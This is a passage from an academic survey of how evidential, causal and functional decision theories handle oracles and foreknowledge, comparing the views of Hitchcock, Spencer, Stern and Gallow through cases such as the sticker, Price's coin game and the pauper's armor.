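It does not defend a version of CDT that recommends the $50 bet. A two-boxer can give Joyce's reply that one-boxers passed up $1,000, but someone who bets on heads after hearing from the oracle has no such reply. The coin was going to land tails in any case, so even by a causal decision theorist's standards they would have been $50 better off declining.

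## Rival answers since 2016, including functional decision theory

Bales answered Price by comparing versions of CDT that differ about what an act would bring about. In the same year, Christopher Hitchcock proposed changing when an agent takes foreknowledge into account.

### Supposing the act before using the evidence

In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock (2016) built on a 1994 proposal by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour. Meek and Glymour represented a decision as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and they treated a choice as an intervention, which sets the act from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. An intervention is no evidence of what a predictor did earlier, so people who see their choices this way take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Hitchcock extended the method to crystal balls and time travelers.

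In standard CDT, you update on all your evidence and then work out what each act would cause. Hitchcock reverses the order, so you suppose the act first and then update on the evidence. The order makes no difference with ordinary evidence, but can matter when the evidence concerns something your act affects.

Gallow illustrates this with a case whose structure comes from John Roberts. On Christmas Eve there are two gifts under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have to put a sticker on one of them, which makes no difference to who gets what. An oracle tells you that the gift you put the sticker on contains the toy. Getting the toy is worth 1 to you and getting the coal 0.

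Before the oracle speaks, you think you are equally likely to have the toy or the coal. On Hitchcock's method, you suppose that you put the sticker on your own gift, which leaves both possibilities open. The oracle's report then rules out the coal, so this act is worth 1. If you suppose instead that you put the sticker on your sister's gift, the report implies that she has the toy, so that act is worth 0.

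Standard CDT starts with the report, which leaves two possibilities. Either you have the toy and will put the sticker on your own gift, or you have the coal and will put it on hers. Moving the sticker wouldn't change what is in the gifts, so both acts are worth 0.5 and you have no reason to prefer either.

Gallow defends this indifference. The sticker lets you control what you should believe about your gift, but not the gift itself. Suppose your sister can pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift, and you can see inside both gifts. Whatever you see, she would be wasting her money. Gallow compares this to a choice between two boxes that always contain the same amount, $100 each if a predictor expected you to take the left one and $10 each if not. Hitchcock's theory agrees with CDT that you have no reason to prefer the left box. It is hard to see why an oracle should make a difference if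 a predictor doesn't.

This objection should persuade people who already accept CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem. It won't persuade Roberts, because Gallow assumes that putting the sticker on your gift doesn't cause Santa to have given you the toy, and Roberts concludes that it does.

Hitchcock's method gives the right answer for the $50 bet on heads. If you suppose that you bet and then learn that the coin will land tails, you expect to lose $50. But the method agrees with EDT about the sticker, and it would favor taking one box in Price's two-box coin game. Meek and Glymour had thought that EDT and CDT disagree only about whether a choice is an intervention. Gallow points out that the two theories disagree about the sticker even if the choice is an intervention.

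In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz argues that fixing three problems with Meek and Glymour's approach leads back to roughly the theory Lewis held in 1981. If so, the approach would not settle how to use foreknowledge, since Lewis's theory left that open.

### Functional decision theory and foreknown coins

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes that you should choose as if fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever anything runs or models that procedure. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. A good predictor models your procedure, so the prediction matches your choice, just as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum. When you imagine taking both boxes, you should therefore imagine that the predictor expected it. FDT doesn't recommend giving up smoking to avoid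 bad news about your health when a condition causes both smoking and cancer. The condition doesn't model your reasoning, so you should imagine it staying the same whatever you decide.

Without the symbols for the agent's model of the world, the formulas in the paper tell the agent to choose the act *a* that maximizes:

CDT: E(V | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*))

E(V) is the expected payoff, and "do" means setting something to a value and changing only what depends on it. CDT applies "do" to the physical act, while FDT applies it to the decision procedure's output in response to observation *x*. A CDT agent updates on *x*, but an FDT agent uses *x* only to identify which output to set.

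This has a strange result when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor adds the million only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind if they saw the million. Under CDT and EDT, someone who can see the million should take both boxes. Under FDT, they should take only one, because people whose procedure outputs "take both" on seeing the million will rarely see it. Assessed this way, taking one box is worth about $990,000 and taking both about $11,000.

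A blackmail case in the paper is closer to the sticker. You hear a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends you a letter only if either there are no termites and you will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and you won't pay. Under EDT, you should pay, because paying after you get the letter is strong evidence that the house has no termites. Under CDT and FDT, you should refuse. In FDT's analysis, your policy on paying affects whether you get the letter but not whether you have termites.

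Yudkowsky and Soares don't apply their formula to foreknown coins, but it seems to give clear answers. In one such case, you are offered the $50 bet on heads after an oracle reports how the coin will land. How the coin lands doesn't depend on a model of your decision procedure, so the chance of tails is one-half whatever your procedure outputs. If your procedure outputs "bet" on hearing "tails", you lose $50 in that half of the cases. In the other half the oracle says "heads", and what you do depends on your procedure's output for that report instead. Betting after a report of tails therefore costs you $25 on average, so under FDT you should decline.

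FDT also seems to favor taking both boxes in Price's coin game. For simplicity, suppose that you play once and that Satan is always right. He tells you that the toss will suit your choice, landing tails if you take one box and heads if you take both, but he speaks only when this will be true.

| Response to Satan's message | Coin lands tails (million in box) | Coin lands heads (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
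| Take one box | Satan speaks; you get $1,000,000 | Satan is silent |
| Take both boxes | Satan is silent | Satan speaks; you get $1,000 |

If you would take one box when Satan is silent, a policy of taking one box after his message is worth $500,000 on average, and a policy of taking both is worth $500,500. The difference is also $500 if you would take both boxes when he is silent. Your policy affects when you hear from Satan, but not how often the coin lands tails.

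This answer is awkward for FDT's supporters because Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the theory mainly by saying that its followers end up with more. Among people who hear from Satan, those who take one box end up far richer. FDT's supporters would have to reply that this comparison leaves out the cases in which Satan says nothing. Among people who get the blackmailer's letter, those who pay also look better off, since none of them have termites.

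The answer also depends on judging that the coin is unconnected to your decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no general method for working out what depends on a procedure, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. If Satan controlled the toss by simulating you, the coin would be like Newcomb's predictor, and FDT would recommend taking one box.

### Whether crystal balls are possible

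In *No Crystal Balls*, Spencer (2018) argues that crystal balls, in Hall's broad sense of the term, are impossible. If so, critics can't use them to construct counterexamples to CDT.

Spencer agrees that it would be terrible to advise someone who has learned that the coin will land tails to take the $50 bet. According to Gallow, Spencer blames the assumption that the coin still has a one-half chance of landing heads. On this view, if you know that the coin will land tails, the chance of heads is already zero, so CDT can use the chances and still recommend declining. This is close to Hall's view that when there is a reliable report of tails, the chance of tails is high. It would also allow a simpler version of the Principal Principle, with no exception for inadmissible evidence.

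Gallow replies that the chance stays at one half and only your credence should change. This description seems more natural, since hearing about a toss doesn't alter the coin. On this view, the mistake is to assume that the probability that you would win if you bet must equal the chance of winning.

Like Hall, Gallow notes that it could be reasonable to take foreknowledge seriously even if foreknowledge is impossible. Spencer's conclusion wouldn't settle whether a person with good but misleading evidence for an oracle should bet.

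### Treating foreknowledge as if something else caused it

Reuben Stern, a philosopher at Duke University, takes cases of foreknowledge at face value and revises Meek and Glymour's approach to deal with them. In an example from *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* (Stern 2021), smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs. You would enjoy smoking, and an oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you should smoke, since your lungs will blacken whether or not you do.

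Hitchcock's method gives the same advice, but the two approaches differ in a later example from Stern's *The Chances of Choices*. You are pregnant, and an oracle tells you your baby will be underweight. Either smoking or a genetic condition could be the cause, and the genetic condition is much more dangerous. You would find smoking slightly unpleasant. If you suppose you smoke and then update on the baby's weight, the genetic condition becomes less likely, which is a reason to smoke. A causal decision theorist should reject this reasoning, because smoking can't change the baby's genes.

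Stern proposes reasoning as if something unconnected to your choice had made the baby underweight. Smoking is then no evidence about the baby's genes, and you should not smoke. The same method explains the advice to smoke in the earlier example, because your lungs would blacken whether or not you smoked.

### Holding fixed what the choice doesn't influence

Gallow (2022) thinks that CDT can keep the usual order, in which you update on the evidence first, given the right account of what would happen if you acted differently. The argument starts with an observation by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Suppose you refuse a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. When you refused, the bet had only a 50% chance of winning. But it now seems certain that you would have won if you had bet.

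The natural explanation is that we imagine you betting and keep the result of the toss fixed, because betting doesn't influence it. Gallow turns this into a rule called Causal Independence: if your choice doesn't influence whether something is true, it would stay true, or stay false, whichever act you chose.

This assumption makes the $50 bet worth −$50 to anyone who knows the coin will land tails. Its support doesn't depend on oracles, since Morgenbesser's observation is about an ordinary coin.

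### The pauper and the armor

Causal Independence helps less when the oracle reports something your choice does influence, as in the case that gives Bales's paper its title. You are a pauper who must go into battle tomorrow. You have a 10% chance of surviving without armor and a 90% chance with it, but armor would cost your life savings. An oracle tells you that you will survive. Stern traces this case to Lewis's 1982 letter to Rabinowicz and notes that it has the same structure as the case of smoking and blackened lungs.

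Gallow assigns 10 to surviving and 1 to keeping your savings. If *p* is your credence that you will buy the armor, then:

U(buy) = 9 + *p*

U(don't buy) = 11 − 9*p*

You should buy the armor if *p* is above one fifth and keep your savings if it is below. Someone about to buy the armor should think it will probably save their life, but someone about to go without it knows they will survive anyway, so buying it would be a waste.

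Gallow concedes that CDT's advice depends on what you expect to do and that this is a defect, because an act shouldn't become permissible just because you expect to do it. But the defect isn't specific to foreknowledge. In a well-known problem from Gibbard and Harper, Death has predicted whether you will go to Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting for you there. Whichever city you set out for, CDT recommends going to the other, because you would be safer there.

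Bales argued that the pauper's problem doesn't threaten CDT because different versions of CDT can deliver whichever verdict you prefer. Gallow objects that the two versions Bales uses to get a firm "buy" and a firm "don't buy" each violate either Strong Centering or Causal Independence, so they give bad advice in other cases. For example, a version without Causal Independence can give the wrong advice about the $50 bet.

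To show why Strong Centering is needed, Gallow imagines a choice between flipping a black coin and a white one. The black coin has a two-thirds chance of landing heads. If you flip it, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white coin, you win and lose nothing. An oracle says that the coin you flip will land tails. Without Strong Centering, CDT values flipping the black coin at $30 even for someone who is certain to flip it and therefore certain to lose $90.

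If Gallow is right, Bales's defense of CDT is incomplete. A theory that satisfies both rules does well on bets like the $50 one, but it gives the pauper no firm answer.

### What counts as a genuine choice

Gallow rejects the advice to smoke when you know that your lungs will blacken. If smoking is the only likely cause, and a person smokes and dies of cancer, their own choice killed them, even though an oracle foresaw the result. In Gallow's simpler example, you can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle tells you that you will soon be $100 richer. If you treat that as settled by something other than your choice, you must conclude that you will be $100 richer even if you take the $1. Stern's method therefore seems to permit taking the $1.

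Stern replies that in these examples you are certain that your evidence results from the very choice you are making, so you have no genuine choice and the standards of practical rationality don't apply. This reply resembles Lewis's tentative suggestion that foreknowledge removes something we need in order to distinguish rational from irrational conduct. The reply avoids bad advice by giving no advice at all, but it is hard to believe that there is nothing wrong with taking $1 instead of $100.

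Stern's *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (2026), a short essay for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, explains what a genuine choice might require. The strongest condition, "chance indifference", is that each option has the same chance before you choose. Learning that your baby will be underweight would violate this condition by raising the chance that you will smoke above one half. This gives Stern a reason to treat the low weight as if something other than smoking had caused it.

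Chance indifference is very demanding, since habits and upbringing make some choices more likely than others. Stern acknowledges this and says that people who reject such conditions may have the start of a new argument against CDT's recommendations.

### The three theories compared

Some of an oracle's reports hold whatever you do, such as the report that a coin will land tails. Others depend on your act or describe how it will match something else, such as the report about the sticker. The table compares EDT, FDT and a version of CDT that satisfies Strong Centering and Causal Independence. The FDT column uses Yudkowsky and Soares's formula.

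| Decision | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 bet on heads, with tails foreknown | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Sticker | Put it on your own gift | No preference | No preference |
| Price's two-box coin game | Take one box | Take both | Take both |
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | Take both | Take one box |
| Pauper's problem | Keep your savings | Buy armor if more than 20% sure you will | Depends on what you would do without the report |

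All three theories agree when the report is true whatever you do. Such cases count against versions of CDT that rely only on the chances, but they give no reason to prefer EDT or FDT to a repaired version of CDT.

In the sticker case and the coin game, what you can infer from the report depends on your act, but your act doesn't affect the gift or the coin. FDT gives the same answers as CDT in both cases because neither Santa nor the coin models your reasoning. Unlike EDT and CDT, FDT treats the coin game differently from Newcomb's problem, so a person can take one box in Newcomb's problem without accepting that they should do the same in the fair-coin game.

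The theories disagree most about the pauper, whose act does influence the outcome. EDT recommends keeping the savings, because the pauper is certain to survive either way. FDT's answer depends on details the story leaves out. Suppose the oracle speaks only to people who will survive, and the pauper would go without armor after hearing nothing. A policy of buying armor after hearing the good news then leads to survival about 90% of the time, compared with 10% for a policy of not buying it, so FDT favors buying. But if the pauper would instead buy armor after hearing nothing, most or all of that advantage disappears.
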